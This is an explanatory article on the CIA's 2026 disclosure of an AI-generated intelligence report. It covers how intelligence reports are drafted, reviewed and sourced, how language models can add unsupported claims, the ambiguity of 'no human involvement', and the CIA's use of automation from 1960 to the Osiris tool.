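# The CIA's AI-written intelligence report of 2026 and earlier uses of AI by intelligence agencies

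## How an intelligence report is made and where AI can enter

Intelligence agencies collect information, much of it secret, about foreign governments, armed forces and other groups, and report it to officials who make decisions. The officials depend on the agencies because they cannot observe these things themselves. US policymakers, for example, do not sit in on other countries' foreign policy meetings. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, therefore describes intelligence as a delegation in *AI and Expertise*, an article published by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), because decision-makers rely on others to do part of their observing and interpreting.

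In April 2026 the CIA disclosed that it had used artificial intelligence (AI) to generate an intelligence report. Semafor, in *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), described it as the first written without human involvement. That phrase could describe very different arrangements, because making a report takes five steps. Someone chooses a question, chooses the inputs (the documents, images or conversations to work from), drafts a text, reviews it and releases it to readers outside the team, which agencies call dissemination. A machine can do one of these steps while people do the rest.

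### Raw and finished intelligence

A raw intelligence report contains what one source or sensor supplied, with notes on reliability but little interpretation. Finished intelligence gives policymakers a judgment based on many sources. The FBI's *Intelligence Branch* calls raw intelligence "the dots" and finished intelligence the work of connecting them. The FBI sends both kinds to readers, so a raw report is a product in its own right.

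The CIA's *Directorate of Operations* collects raw intelligence from human sources, and its case officers may serve abroad to do so. The *Directorate of Analysis* writes finished intelligence. Its analysts receive raw material from Operations and other agencies and add open sources such as foreign newspapers, according to AFIO, an association of former intelligence officers. They publish mainly in the World Intelligence Review, a daily electronic publication for senior officials, the military and Congress. They also contribute to the President's Daily Brief, which only the president, the vice president and a few chosen officials receive, and write memos to answer particular questions.

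When AI writes a raw report, it has to convey one account faithfully, and a checker can compare the result with the original. That comparison isn't possible for finished intelligence, because the AI has to judge what several incomplete and conflicting accounts mean together, and no original of that judgment exists.

### From a purchase order to an assessment

A White House official might want to know whether a country is preparing to move troops to its northern border. Requests like this from policymakers start the process, according to the CIA's *Intelligence Cycle*. A collection management officer in the Directorate of Operations then turns the request into questions that a source might be able to answer. The CIA's job advertisement *Collection Management Officer* (2019) described the work as managing a "two-way dialogue" between the readers of intelligence and the directorate.

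A case officer abroad has an agent in the procurement office of the country's defence ministry. (The CIA calls the foreigner who supplies the information an agent and the American who collects it an officer.) At a meeting in May, the agent says that the ministry has ordered 400 heavy trucks for delivery by September, and that he saw the signed order. The raw report has this one source, and the case officer decides which parts of the conversation to pass on. The officer then writes perhaps three sentences on the order and one on the source, who has direct access to procurement papers and a good record. The report contains no speculation about the border.

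The collection management officer reviews the report, checking that it is accurate and clear and that nothing in it would expose the agent. If only four people saw the order, the report may have to omit the date the order was signed. Someone must then approve the truck report for release. A ClearanceJobs advertisement for a senior collection management officer who handles overt sources lists approving the dissemination of sensitive raw intelligence among the duties.

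Even a short report of this kind can represent its source faithfully and still be ambiguous. In December 2016 US agencies completed an assessment of Russia's attempt to influence that year's presidential election. One of its main conclusions, that Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win, relied on a single CIA report. According to the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), a senior operations officer said of one clause in that report that "five people read it five ways". The reviewers checked the clause against the underlying material and found that it represented the material accurately. Software that condenses an agent's words might keep such an ambiguity or might remove it without anyone noticing.

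Some weeks later, an analyst in the Directorate of Analysis takes up the truck report to work out what the government intends, a broader question than what the ministry bought. The question may have come from an official who wants a memo before a meeting, or from the analyst's own research. Choosing the inputs takes more work this time. The analyst compares the agent's account with satellite images of new vehicle parks near the border and a local press article about the army's ageing trucks, and looks for contrary evidence.

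That choice can bias the result before drafting begins. The 2016 assessment drew on 173 reports from the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and on 74 citations of open sources. The CIA reviewers found that in one instance the assessment cited part of a report but left out information from it that conflicted with the "aspired" judgment.

Once the analyst has a draft, colleagues elsewhere comment on it in a step the agencies call coordination. A chain of managers reviews it, and editors and mapmakers help prepare it for readers. For a formal assessment on behalf of several agencies, a separate body, the National Intelligence Council, normally assigns the drafting and manages the coordination and review, and the process can take months. In 2016 the CIA had less than a week to draft such an assessment and less than two days to formally coordinate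 it with other agencies. The council saw the final draft only hours before publication. Coordination still changed the substance, as the NSA would accept only moderate confidence in the "aspired" judgment, while the CIA and the FBI stayed at high.

The disputed judgment was about President Trump, and his CIA director, John Ratcliffe, ordered that review, so its criticism of the 2016 officials warrants some caution. Its description of normal procedure is less likely to be biased.

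The truck assessment is a more ordinary piece. Once the analyst's managers approve it, it appears in the World Intelligence Review.

The agency can still withdraw a product after release. In February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the CIA to retract or substantively revise 19 finished products. The CIA (2026) said they fell short of analytic standards and political independence. A presidential advisory board had picked them out of hundreds from the previous decade, and an internal review agreed with the board. Michael Ellis, the deputy director who disclosed the AI-written report in April, led that review. The three products that the CIA made public concern women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives, so a reader may suspect that the selection was political too. If the board was right, the ordinary review before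 release had let 19 substandard products through.

### The standards for analysis and sourcing

The standards that Ratcliffe invoked include a set that applies to every US intelligence agency. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, established them in 2007 and revised them in 2015 and again in 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. Their official text is Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations and timely, and must draw on all available sources. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards, which are the working rules for what an analyst puts on paper. An analyst should:

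- describe the quality and credibility of the sources;
- express and explain the uncertainty in major judgments;
- keep information from sources apart from assumptions and judgments;
- assess plausible alternative explanations;
- address what matters to the reader, including the implications;
- argue clearly and logically, with the main message first;
- state whether a judgment has changed since earlier products;
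- make the most accurate judgments possible, without dodging difficult ones for fear of being wrong;
- use maps, charts or images where they convey something better than words.

The most exact rule requires analysts to express likelihood in terms from a fixed scale, preferably from the same column throughout.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
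| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence refers to the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment rather than the likelihood of the event. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a tossed coin has an even chance of landing heads. Because readers confuse the two, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

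Here is a sentence about the trucks that fails:

> We have high confidence that the ministry will probably move troops north, as reports of its truck purchases show.

It joins confidence to likelihood. It gives the reader no idea who reported the purchases or how that person knew. And with "show" it passes off a guess about troops as something the sources reported, when all they reported was an order for trucks. This version does better:

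> The ministry will probably use the 400 trucks to move troops north by October, judging from a purchase order that a source with direct access saw in May and from satellite images of new vehicle parks.

A reader can tell the judgment, its likelihood and its basis apart. The analyst states confidence in a separate sentence. Here it is moderate, because one person saw the order and no source has reported where the trucks will go. The rest of the assessment should also address the more ordinary explanation, that the army is replacing an old fleet, and name a sign that would favour it, such as an auction of the old vehicles.

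Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets the rules for citations. The analyst must add a numbered endnote wherever the text cites a source directly or a judgment depends on one. The endnote gives the source's producer, date and classification, and a label for retrieving it. The text or the endnote should also briefly describe the source's strengths and weaknesses. ODNI encourages analysts to summarize the whole source base and identify the sources that matter most to the key judgments. In an emergency, an agency may release a product without full sourcing, but it must add the sourcing and reissue the product within 30 days.

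Both directives concern analytic products, so the raw truck report falls outside them. In the finished assessment, Directive 206 applies, and an endnote should point to the most original source in usable form. An analyst who read only a machine's summary of the truck report and cited the summary would be breaking that rule. In December 2024, ODNI added a standard for citing public and commercial information, and the standard also covers services that run on AI, according to Federal News Network.

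### How a language model drafts

Generative AI produces new text, images or code. The kind that writes prose is usually a large language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To get a draft about the trucks, an analyst gives the model an instruction, the raw report, notes on the images and the press article. The model processes all of this as one long text. It calculates a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the draft is complete. Because the agent's report is part of the text, "400 trucks" is a far more probable continuation than "300 trucks". But the model also draws on patterns from its training, and nothing in the procedure ensures that every sentence is based on the documents. It may write "likely" because such assessments usually contain the word, even if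 no estimate of 55 to 80 percent supports it.

Such errors are hard to spot because the prose around them is good. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, that analysts may give them too much weight, and that the models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses. Developers can reduce the problem by having the software search an archive for more documents or check its draft against them. The software then helps choose the inputs and review the draft, as well as writing it.

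Template filling is an older way to generate text by computer. A person writes a sentence in advance with gaps for the ministry, the number and the date, and a program fills the gaps from a database. The same data always produce the same sentence. A wrong figure in the database produces a wrong report, but the program cannot add a claim about the border, because nobody wrote a sentence about the border. It also cannot express the doubt of an agent who thinks the order was for 400 trucks but saw the page only briefly, unless someone foresaw that case. A language model can express that doubt, but it can also leave it out.

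With either method, no one writes the individual report sentence by sentence. With a template, though, a person has written the wording in advance, so the machine's part is close to clerical.

### What "no human involvement" can mean

Suppose a language model drafts the truck assessment. The analyst chose the question and the documents, and a manager corrects two paragraphs and approves the release. "No human involvement" would then mean only that no person wrote any of the draft before the manager corrected it, since people did the other four steps.

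It could instead mean no human review. The analyst sets the question and supplies the documents, the model drafts the text, and it reaches its readers before anyone at the CIA has read it. A mistaken "400" or an unsupported "likely" would go straight to a policymaker. This arrangement seems to conflict with ODNI's Directive 206, which defines a disseminated analytic product as one that the agency has "reviewed or validated". However, the definition dates from 2015 and does not specify that a person must do the reviewing, so an agency might argue that an automated check was enough. A separate US rule addresses reports based solely on AI. Human review also varies in thoroughness. A manager who approves forty machine drafts in a morning has reviewed them in some sense, but people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias.

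In the broadest sense, no person acts at any step from question to release. Software that monitors incoming raw reports picks out the order for 400 trucks, selects it as the subject of an assessment, retrieves the images and the press article, writes the text, checks it against Directive 203 and sends it out. Such a report would still depend on people. Engineers built the system, and an official gave it access to the archives, told it to watch for military purchases and allowed it to publish. In the truck case, a defence ministry clerk also read a purchase order and took the risk of telling the CIA about it.

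## The AI-written report the CIA disclosed in April 2026

Michael Ellis disclosed the report in a speech on 9 April 2026, at a summit on AI and intelligence in Washington. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security, hosted the summit. More than 700 people attended, according to SCSP's *AI+ Intelligence*. Reporters focused mostly on what Ellis said about the CIA's plans for AI and its competition with China. He also mentioned that the agency had, for the first time, used AI to generate an intelligence report.

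The written accounts quote him on many other points but only paraphrase his disclosure of the report, and the paraphrases differ on how much the AI did. SCSP has directed readers to videos of the summit on its YouTube channel, and a recording of the remark would be better evidence than any paraphrase.

### How the accounts describe the report

A reporter at the event wrote *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), which ran in Defense One and, in a slightly longer version, in Government Executive. SCSP, which hosted the event, published a summary titled *AI+Intelligence Summit*. A technologist who heard the speech wrote *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026) for Legal Tech Monitor. Politico also covered the speech, and the blog Simple News Channel reposted its article as *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026).

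Other outlets worked from Politico's article. OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies* repeats its opening paragraphs, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* condenses it. Semafor published its item eight days after the speech and may have taken its description of the report from Politico, since the item's only quotation from Ellis also appears in Politico's article.

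| Account | Description of the report | When the CIA made it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense One | the CIA used AI "to generate an intelligence report" | "last year" in the text, "recently" above it |
| Government Executive | the same | "recently" |
| SCSP | "first-ever AI-assisted intelligence report" | "recent" |
| Legal Tech Monitor | "first-ever intelligence report generated by AI" | no date |
| Politico | "first-ever autonomous intelligence report" | "recently" |
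| The Decoder | "first fully autonomous intelligence report" | "recently" |
| Semafor | "written without human involvement" | no date |

The claim became stronger as news outlets repeated it. Politico wrote "autonomous", The Decoder added "fully", and Semafor said no humans were involved. Ellis had described a first for the CIA, but Semafor's opening sentence called the report the first by anyone. Two paragraphs later, Semafor wrote only that it "may be" the first with no human involvement.

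SCSP's term "AI-assisted" doesn't explain why Ellis would call the report a first. In a May 2024 interview published by Fortune (2024), the CIA's technology chief said the agency was already using language models, mainly to summarise material. Any report an analyst wrote with the help of such a summary would already have been AI-assisted. The most likely explanation for calling the 2026 report a first is that AI wrote the text itself.

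"Autonomous" may well have been Ellis's own word, since Politico's reporter quoted him closely on other matters. But Ellis also said in the same speech that within a decade the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner", and a reporter condensing the speech could have moved the adjective from one passage to the other. Or the CIA may have let a system run by itself once, as a trial, years before it expects to work that way every day.

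The safest reading is therefore Defense One's, that the CIA used AI to generate a report. That describes only drafting, one of the five steps in making a report. It does not establish who chose the question and the inputs, or who, if anyone, reviewed the text and released it.

Ellis's assurances in the speech about human involvement concern future tools, not the report. Government Executive wrote that humans "would still be looped into the process", referring to analysts' work with AI assistants that the CIA plans to introduce. Politico quoted Ellis on keeping "human beings" in charge of key decisions, but in connection with the larger part that AI might play in later years. It is unclear from either remark whether anyone read the CIA's AI-written report before it was distributed, or whether it was distributed at all.

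### Raw or finished

Legal Tech Monitor called the report "a milestone for the Directorate of Operations", which produces raw reports. If that is right, the AI probably wrote a raw report. It might have turned a case officer's notes on a meeting into the few sentences that other people read, such as the ones about the 400 trucks. That would be a much smaller step than judging what a foreign government intends to do with the trucks.

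No other account of the speech mentions the directorate, so the detail remains unconfirmed. The technologist's notes also seem imprecise. He wrote that automated agents "are now scanning" streams of data for odd patterns, while Defense One described this triage as something the planned tools would do. He also wrote that the CIA had doubled its reporting on foreign technology in 2025, but his table listed the change as an increase of 200 percent, which would be a tripling. Tripling was his figure for a different category, open-source reporting on new technology. He could similarly have attributed the report to the wrong directorate.

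Politico's article suggests that the report was finished intelligence. The article is about analysis, and it introduces the report right after describing how CIA officers combine fragments of information into "holistic assessments" for policymakers. But the reporter chose that order, and Ellis may have made the remark in another context, so the report could be of either kind based on the published evidence.

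### What the CIA has not disclosed

No account of the speech gives any of the following:

- the subject, and whether a person or a program chose it;
- the sources, which could be one agent's account, intercepted messages, satellite images, newspapers or some mixture;
- the model and its developer, and whether the software could search the CIA's archives or saw only the documents that someone gave it;
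- the length;
- the readers, who could be policymakers, other analysts or only the team that ran the project;
- whether anyone reviewed or edited the text, and how thoroughly;
- whether a label told readers that AI had written it;
- the date.

The report's date is the open question with the most evidence. Defense One's sentence about the report begins with "last year", which would mean 2025. Government Executive's version of the same sentence uses "last year" for the CIA's AI projects and "recently" for the report. SCSP counted the report among the agency's more than 300 AI projects, a figure that the news accounts give for 2025. A date in late 2025 would fit every account, but early 2026 would also fit if Defense One's editors cut a word. The date affects which agency was first, since the US agency that analyses satellite images also had machine-generated reports in 2025.

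Intelligence agencies ordinarily keep a report's subject and sources secret, because disclosing that the CIA has a report on a particular ministry also discloses that the CIA can get information from inside it. That reason hardly applies to how the report was reviewed and labelled. Ellis could have said whether an analyst had checked it without exposing any source, and the answer would have settled whether "without human involvement" was a fair description.

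The accounts also contain almost nothing about the report's quality. Legal Tech Monitor wrote that the CIA had "successfully" produced the report but gave no measure of success. Ellis may have meant that the text was as good as an analyst's, or only that the software produced a complete report.

### AI co-workers and teams of agents

Elsewhere in the speech, Ellis said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. Politico wrote that the agency "tested" them, and gave processing large datasets and translation as examples. Many tests never lead to a tool that people use, so the figure is a poor measure of how much the CIA used AI in its daily work by then.

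Ellis said that within about two years, every platform CIA analysts use would have AI "co-workers" built in. He described them as "a kind of classified version of generative AI" for basic tasks. They would sort incoming material and flag trends for analysts to investigate. According to Defense One, he said a co-worker "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards.

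A key judgment is a main conclusion of a finished intelligence product, usually given with a likelihood and a level of confidence. In the truck assessment, it would be the prediction that the ministry will probably use the trucks to move troops north. Ellis's distinction between drafting and thinking is hard to maintain for a sentence like that, because if a model drafts it, the word "probably" is already an estimate. The analyst can change it, but an analyst who starts from a plausible answer instead of from the evidence may never consider the estimate he or she would have reached alone.

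Software can check a draft against some tradecraft standards more easily than others. It can find a sentence that joins a confidence level to a likelihood, or a judgment without an endnote. It would have more trouble deciding whether an assessment is objective, because people disagree about that. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, published three days after Ellis's speech, Stabile (2026) defended one of the products that the CIA had withdrawn in February, the assessment of women in white extremist movements, as strong analysis and took its retraction as a sign of politicisation. Ellis, who had led the CIA's internal review, had reached the opposite verdict on the same text. A program that checks drafts for objectivity would therefore have to follow somebody's idea of it. Politico's reporter saw a hint in the speech that AI might change these disputes over political bias, though Ellis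 did not address them directly.

Under the plan for the next ten years, officers would manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps and choose each next action themselves. SCSP said the purpose was to free officers from sifting data so they could spend their time on critical thinking, mentoring and high-stakes judgment. Legal Tech Monitor described the change as a move from a human "in the loop", who approves each result before it is used, to a human "on the loop", who watches the system work and steps in when it goes wrong.

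An AI co-worker drafts reports and helps review them, while the analyst still chooses the question and releases the product. A team of AI agents would also choose the inputs and might propose the questions. Ellis's promise that people will make the key decisions would then depend on which decisions count as key, and Ellis gave no rule for identifying them. Approving an assessment for the president surely counts, but approving one of dozens of routine reports in a day might not.

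The ten-year figure is also a guess about the technology. In July 2025, Ellis told The Washington Times (2025) that it was "still unclear" when artificial general intelligence (AI that does at least as well as people at every kind of mental work) might arrive, but the CIA was preparing for it anyway.

### Ellis on depending on one supplier

The CIA uses language models from outside developers, which gives those developers some say over how the agency can use them. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had refused to exempt the Pentagon from its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and the White House ordered all federal agencies to phase out its products. Anthropic challenged the move in court.

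Ellis did not name Anthropic on 9 April, but his audience would have had little doubt whom he meant. He said the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, and that it wanted to spread its business across several suppliers. Legal Tech Monitor reported that he also warned against "the trap of thinking that a single company possesses a significant advantage over others". Politico reported him saying that private companies would not dictate how and when the CIA made "lawful use" of their technology.

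The CIA already avoided relying on one supplier before this dispute. Its technology chief said in the 2024 interview that the agency was "not tying our boat" to particular models or vendors, and that it was evaluating and using nearly all the leading ones, both commercial and open source. Fortune reported his reason as being that each new release overtook the last, so no laboratory stayed ahead. By 2026, the risk that a supplier might refuse the agency was a second reason for Ellis.

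His position has some merit, because an agency that has built an AI co-worker into every analytic platform cannot easily stop work when a company changes its terms. But a supplier's terms are also one of the few limits on an intelligence agency's use of AI that the agency does not set itself. Ellis answered with the word "lawful", which leaves the limits to legislators, courts and the government's own lawyers. Changing suppliers would also make reviewers learn to catch a new set of errors, because different models make different mistakes.

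### Keeping unrefined output from policymakers

Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, argued at the same summit that analysts should be free to experiment widely with these tools, as long as a person stays in the loop and unrefined output does not reach policymakers.

The CIA's AI-written report could be unobjectionable or alarming by that test. If a team generated it to see what the software could do and didn't share it, it was the kind of experiment McCool wants. It would fail his test if the CIA sent it to the White House without anyone reading it first.

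McCool's fellow speaker Bruce Frost, another retired CIA executive, stressed that AI lets analysts deliver credible assessments faster. That speed puts pressure on the review that McCool relies on. If drafts arrive ten times as fast and the number of reviewers stays the same, either each draft gets a tenth of the attention or most drafts wait in a queue and the gain in speed disappears.

According to SCSP, a panel on disinformation raised the related danger of automation bias, in this case people trusting an AI system's confident answer when an adversary has poisoned the data behind it. A reviewer who compares a draft with its sources can miss the problem because the sources themselves are wrong. The panel recommended protecting data as critical infrastructure. It also suggested using small language models, trained on narrow and carefully checked material, to look for signs of manipulation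 before a text reaches a policymaker. Those models would also make errors, which someone would have to check.

### What CIA leaders have said since

John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, spoke about AI on 30 June 2026 at an Amazon Web Services summit in Washington. The CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), his prepared text, does not mention the AI-written report. In it, he said the agency would not "make perfect the enemy of good" and would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, quoted the speech as delivered, in which Ratcliffe said the agency could not "afford to wait for a risk-free approach" because none exists.

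If software such as a translation tool performs badly, the CIA can switch it off and buy another. Correcting a report is harder once officials have read it, since they may have already acted on it.

Ratcliffe also said that the CIA had begun a "data sprint" to standardise its data, so that officers could find and combine what different parts of the agency hold. This matters for AI-written reports because a program that chooses its own inputs can use only what it can find. If the report on the trucks is in a format that the program cannot search, its report on the northern border will leave them out.

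The CIA had also begun to buy technology faster. According to Ratcliffe's text, a major piece of technology used to take up to 24 months to acquire and then at least nine more for a security assessment. The new goal for most purchases was six months, and the CIA had made nearly 400 in half a year. Ratcliffe did not explain how much of the time saved came from shortening the security assessment. He also said that "only people can decide which path to follow", a statement general enough to fit an agency whose analysts read every machine draft or none of them.

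Ellis spoke again on 8 September at the Billington cybersecurity summit in Washington. He said the CIA was already giving officers advanced AI models and expected to find more uses for them as it combined them with real data. That is further along than the April promise of AI co-workers within two years, though having access to a model is different from having one built into every analytic platform. Neither MeriTalk's coverage nor *CIA's Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates* (Otto, 2026) adds anything about the AI-written report.

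Otto wrote that AI can cut tasks from hundreds of hours of work to hours, then described how it helps analysts with large sets of intelligence. But in the words that MeriTalk quoted, Ellis was talking about cyberattacks, which he said had once taken "hundreds of hours of manual labor". He gave no figure for how long an intelligence report takes, with or without AI, so his remark doesn't show that the CIA now writes reports that much faster.

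He also said that in five years he wants an "elite" and "minimal" workforce with more technical training. A smaller workforce would have fewer people to read AI drafts. For now the CIA is hiring, and in September Ellis said it was bringing on its largest class of Directorate of Operations officers in 20 years.

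## The CIA's earlier uses of AI, from the 1960s to Osiris

Ellis called the AI-written report a first for the CIA. How new it was depends on what the agency's computers already did. US intelligence officers had been trying to automate parts of their paperwork since about 1960. For decades the software mostly sorted, searched or translated text that people had written. Osiris, a CIA system disclosed in 2023, wrote new sentences for analysts to read and is the closest known precedent for the 2026 report.

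### Becker's case for computers

In *The Computer*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in winter 1960, the information technology pioneer Joseph Becker argued for using computers. About 1,500 documents a day were reaching the central library that served intelligence officers, and its staff had to index, store and find them. Becker expected machines to help with all three tasks. He also described experiments at other agencies that came closer to report writing.

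The National Security Agency was testing what it called analyst profiles, lists of words and phrases that mattered to a particular analyst. A computer compared incoming information with each list and flagged the matches. In the truck example, a profile might contain "trucks", "vehicle park" and the name of the defence ministry, and the computer would flag the agent's report. It would miss a report that said "lorries" unless someone had added that word to the profile.

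The Army was experimenting with automatic abstracts. A program counted the words in a document, separated common words from those likely to carry meaning, and printed the four or five sentences that ranked highest. Because every sentence in the abstract came from the original document, the program could omit something important but, like template filling, could not invent a claim.

Becker warned that a computer "does not 'think'" and that machines only extend human skills. He still expected them to do more in time. Matching words and phrases across many reports might suggest hypotheses that no analyst had considered, and elementary problem-solving might come later. He thought planning and carrying out the changeover would take five to seven years and cost perhaps tens of millions of dollars.

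In June 2026 the same journal published *We Have Been Here Before* (Malphurs, 2026), in which Malphurs, a senior CIA analyst, had an AI model rewrite Becker's article with "AI" in place of "computer" and as few other changes as possible. Malphurs found that the passages on training staff, reorganising work and routing reports to analysts still read plausibly. Becker's remark about thinking held up less well, because what had been a description of how a computer worked in 1960 was a disputed claim when applied to AI in 2026.

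Malphurs concluded that many of the hardest questions concern the institution more than the machine, which fits Becker's pages on training and staffing. Review has changed more, though, because a reviewer checking a 1960 abstract had to look only for omissions.

### The 1964 study of Soviet research

Four years after Becker's article, the CIA (1964) assessed Soviet research on AI, relying chiefly on openly published Soviet literature. It concluded that Soviet work was about as advanced as American work and would progress at least as fast. It judged significant theoretical achievements within five years "highly probable". The analysts called AI a "far out" field whose potential they could see only dimly, but they reasoned that a centrally run state would have much to gain if machines could improve decisions about an economy or national strategy.

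The study also described a conference in Moscow in June 1962, where about 1,000 specialists discussed whether a machine can think. The neurophysiologist P. K. Anokhin argued that a machine could solve only the problems people gave it, using methods people had put into it. The scientists V. M. Glushkov and A. A. Feldbaum replied that some machines already posed and solved smaller problems of their own while working on a larger one.

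Their disagreement bears on what it means to choose an intelligence report's question. Suppose a CIA official asks a system whether a country is preparing for war, and the system decides to investigate truck purchases. The official chose the question in Anokhin's sense, but the report ends up answering a question about truck purchases that the system chose.

### Expert systems

In February 1982 the CIA's Office of Research and Development proposed a programme of what it called intelligent systems. Many of these would now be called expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by hand. The office asked for three extra staff and $7.95 million over five years, starting in the 1984 budget.

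According to the CIA (1982), engineers would build an expert system by interviewing an expert, turning the expert's rules of thumb into a partial prototype, and revising it after the expert had tried it. For example, an analyst might tell them that an army is probably preparing to move if it orders trucks outside its usual cycle and clears land for vehicle parks near a border. The engineers would write this as a rule with two conditions and a conclusion. When both conditions held, the program would draw the conclusion, and a user who asked why could see the rule and the facts behind it.

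The office said such a program could not solve a problem that people could not solve themselves, or one whose solution they could not put into words. It estimated that a substantial system would take two to ten person-years to build. A year later DeLauer (1983), in *Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, estimated that significant results on a single application would take 25 to 50 person-years. That is a lot of work for a set of rules that covers one subject, such as a country's army, when the next request may be about another.

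DeLauer chaired a research council for the intelligence agencies, and his memo went to the deputy director of central intelligence. He wrote that trials of expert systems, language processing and image understanding were already under way. He wanted more laboratories and training, partly because the agencies lost expertise every year as analysts retired or moved on. The CIA had built prototypes in 1980 and 1981 and had an expert-system interface for a hydrology model. It also planned systems to search intercepted communications, recognise targets in images and route cables to the right analyst. The two documents show that the CIA was working seriously on expert systems, but neither describes one that wrote intelligence reports.

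Vice's *The CIA Used Artificial Intelligence to Interrogate Its Own Agents* describes a 1983 CIA document about an experiment in which a program named Analiza repeatedly questioned one of the agency's own agents, whom the document calls Joe Hardesty. A case officer would normally do the questioning.

The research office said its aim was "not to replace people by machines" but to relieve them of routine work so they had more time for creative thinking and analysis. More than forty years later, the CIA made almost the same promise about its plan for teams of AI agents.

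### The 137 projects of 2017

*Artificial Intelligence and Early Automation in CIA Documents*, a history based largely on declassified files, dates the agency's experiments with machine learning to the 2010s. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules dictated by an expert. This makes the long interviews with experts unnecessary, but it leaves no rules that people can read.

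Dawn Meyerriecks, a CIA deputy director responsible for technology, said in September 2017 that the agency had 137 AI projects. Many involved developers in Silicon Valley, according to Arab News' *Data-swamped US spy agencies put hopes on artificial intelligence* (2017). ExecutiveGov described them as pilot projects, including tools that tagged objects in video and others that predicted events from correlations in large datasets. Contemporary reporting therefore supports 137 as a count of trials. Like the count of 300 projects in 2025, it doesn't measure how many tools people came to use.

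Meyerriecks also said the CIA was not ready to use AI for recommendations to leaders, because it could not offer them a conclusion if "nobody understands what happened in the middle", as Defense Daily quoted her. An expert system could at least display its rules. Linda Weissgold, who ran the CIA's analysis directorate until 2023, made the same objection to Bajak (2024) in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, saying that no president would accept "the black box just told me so" as an explanation.

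During Weissgold's tenure the CIA used AI to translate and to alert analysts to important developments outside working hours. Because a description of the development would have been classified, the alert could only be a message to come in and look. As with the analyst profiles of 1960, a machine picked out the item and a person read it and decided what it meant.

Software was already writing text for intelligence officials elsewhere in the US government. In 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency coordinated Sable Spear, an operation against the illicit trade in Chinese fentanyl. Its contractor, Rhombus Power, analysed unclassified data and found twice as many companies in illegal or suspicious trade as analysts working without AI. Bajak reported that the company also used generative AI to give US agencies summaries of evidence for possible criminal cases. It is unknown whether anyone edited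 the summaries. They weaken Semafor's suggestion that no agency had done anything similar, though they don't contradict Ellis.

Rhombus later used generative AI for another government client to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80 percent certainty. One correct forecast is weak evidence of accuracy without a record of the failed ones. Still, AI was estimating the likelihood of an event that analysts would normally assess in finished intelligence.

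### How Osiris works

In September 2023, Randy Nixon told Bloomberg about a new generative AI tool (SiliconANGLE, *The CIA says it’s building a ChatGPT-style generative AI chatbot*, 26 September 2023). Nixon directed the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which collects and analyses public and commercially available information. The tool must have been Osiris, because the CIA's technology chief, Nand Mulchandani, later told Bajak that Osiris was the only use of a large language model the agency had made public (*Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*, 2024). According to Pulju (*Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence*, 2024), Osiris reached initial operational capability in 2023, meaning that people could use a first version in their work.

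Osiris uses only unclassified material. Nixon's unit and its predecessor have supplied other agencies with such material since 1941. Nixon said at a discussion in June 2024 that print, radio and other broadcasts were often still the most useful public sources, although many people now thought only of social media.

Jennifer Ewbank, who led the CIA's digital innovation directorate until early 2024, gave the most detailed public account of the process in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024). She wrote that the agency uses AI to sort incoming material, transcribe speech and translate foreign languages. A language model then condenses the results into summaries. Osiris also depends on data that people have selected over decades and on guidance from subject experts. Mulchandani said it used several models from commercial suppliers, which he would not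 name.

The public accounts don't describe how Osiris picks the items for a summary. If a thousand articles mention an army, software has to rank them, or a person has to decide which newspapers to include. Either method can leave out the one article that contradicts the rest, and a reader would have no reason to suspect the omission.

The summaries carry citations. According to ExecutiveGov, Nixon said analysts could see the original source and ask the system questions, with answers that were "also sourced". An analyst working on the trucks might read a summary of the local press that mentions the army's ageing fleet and cites an article. The analyst could then ask Osiris whether other newspapers discuss replacements and get an answer with more citations. The answer could not mention the 400 trucks, because the agent's report is secret. An answer that there was no sign of a purchase would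 be true only of the material Osiris had searched.

A citation also doesn't guarantee that the article supports the sentence attached to it, so the analyst has to open the article and compare the two. Mulchandani said analysts must be able to annotate and explain the data they cite "with full certainty", and that the CIA's tradecraft had not changed. Osiris makes this possible by directing them to the source. This partly answers Meyerriecks's objection, since citations show which documents the model used but not why it emphasised one over another.

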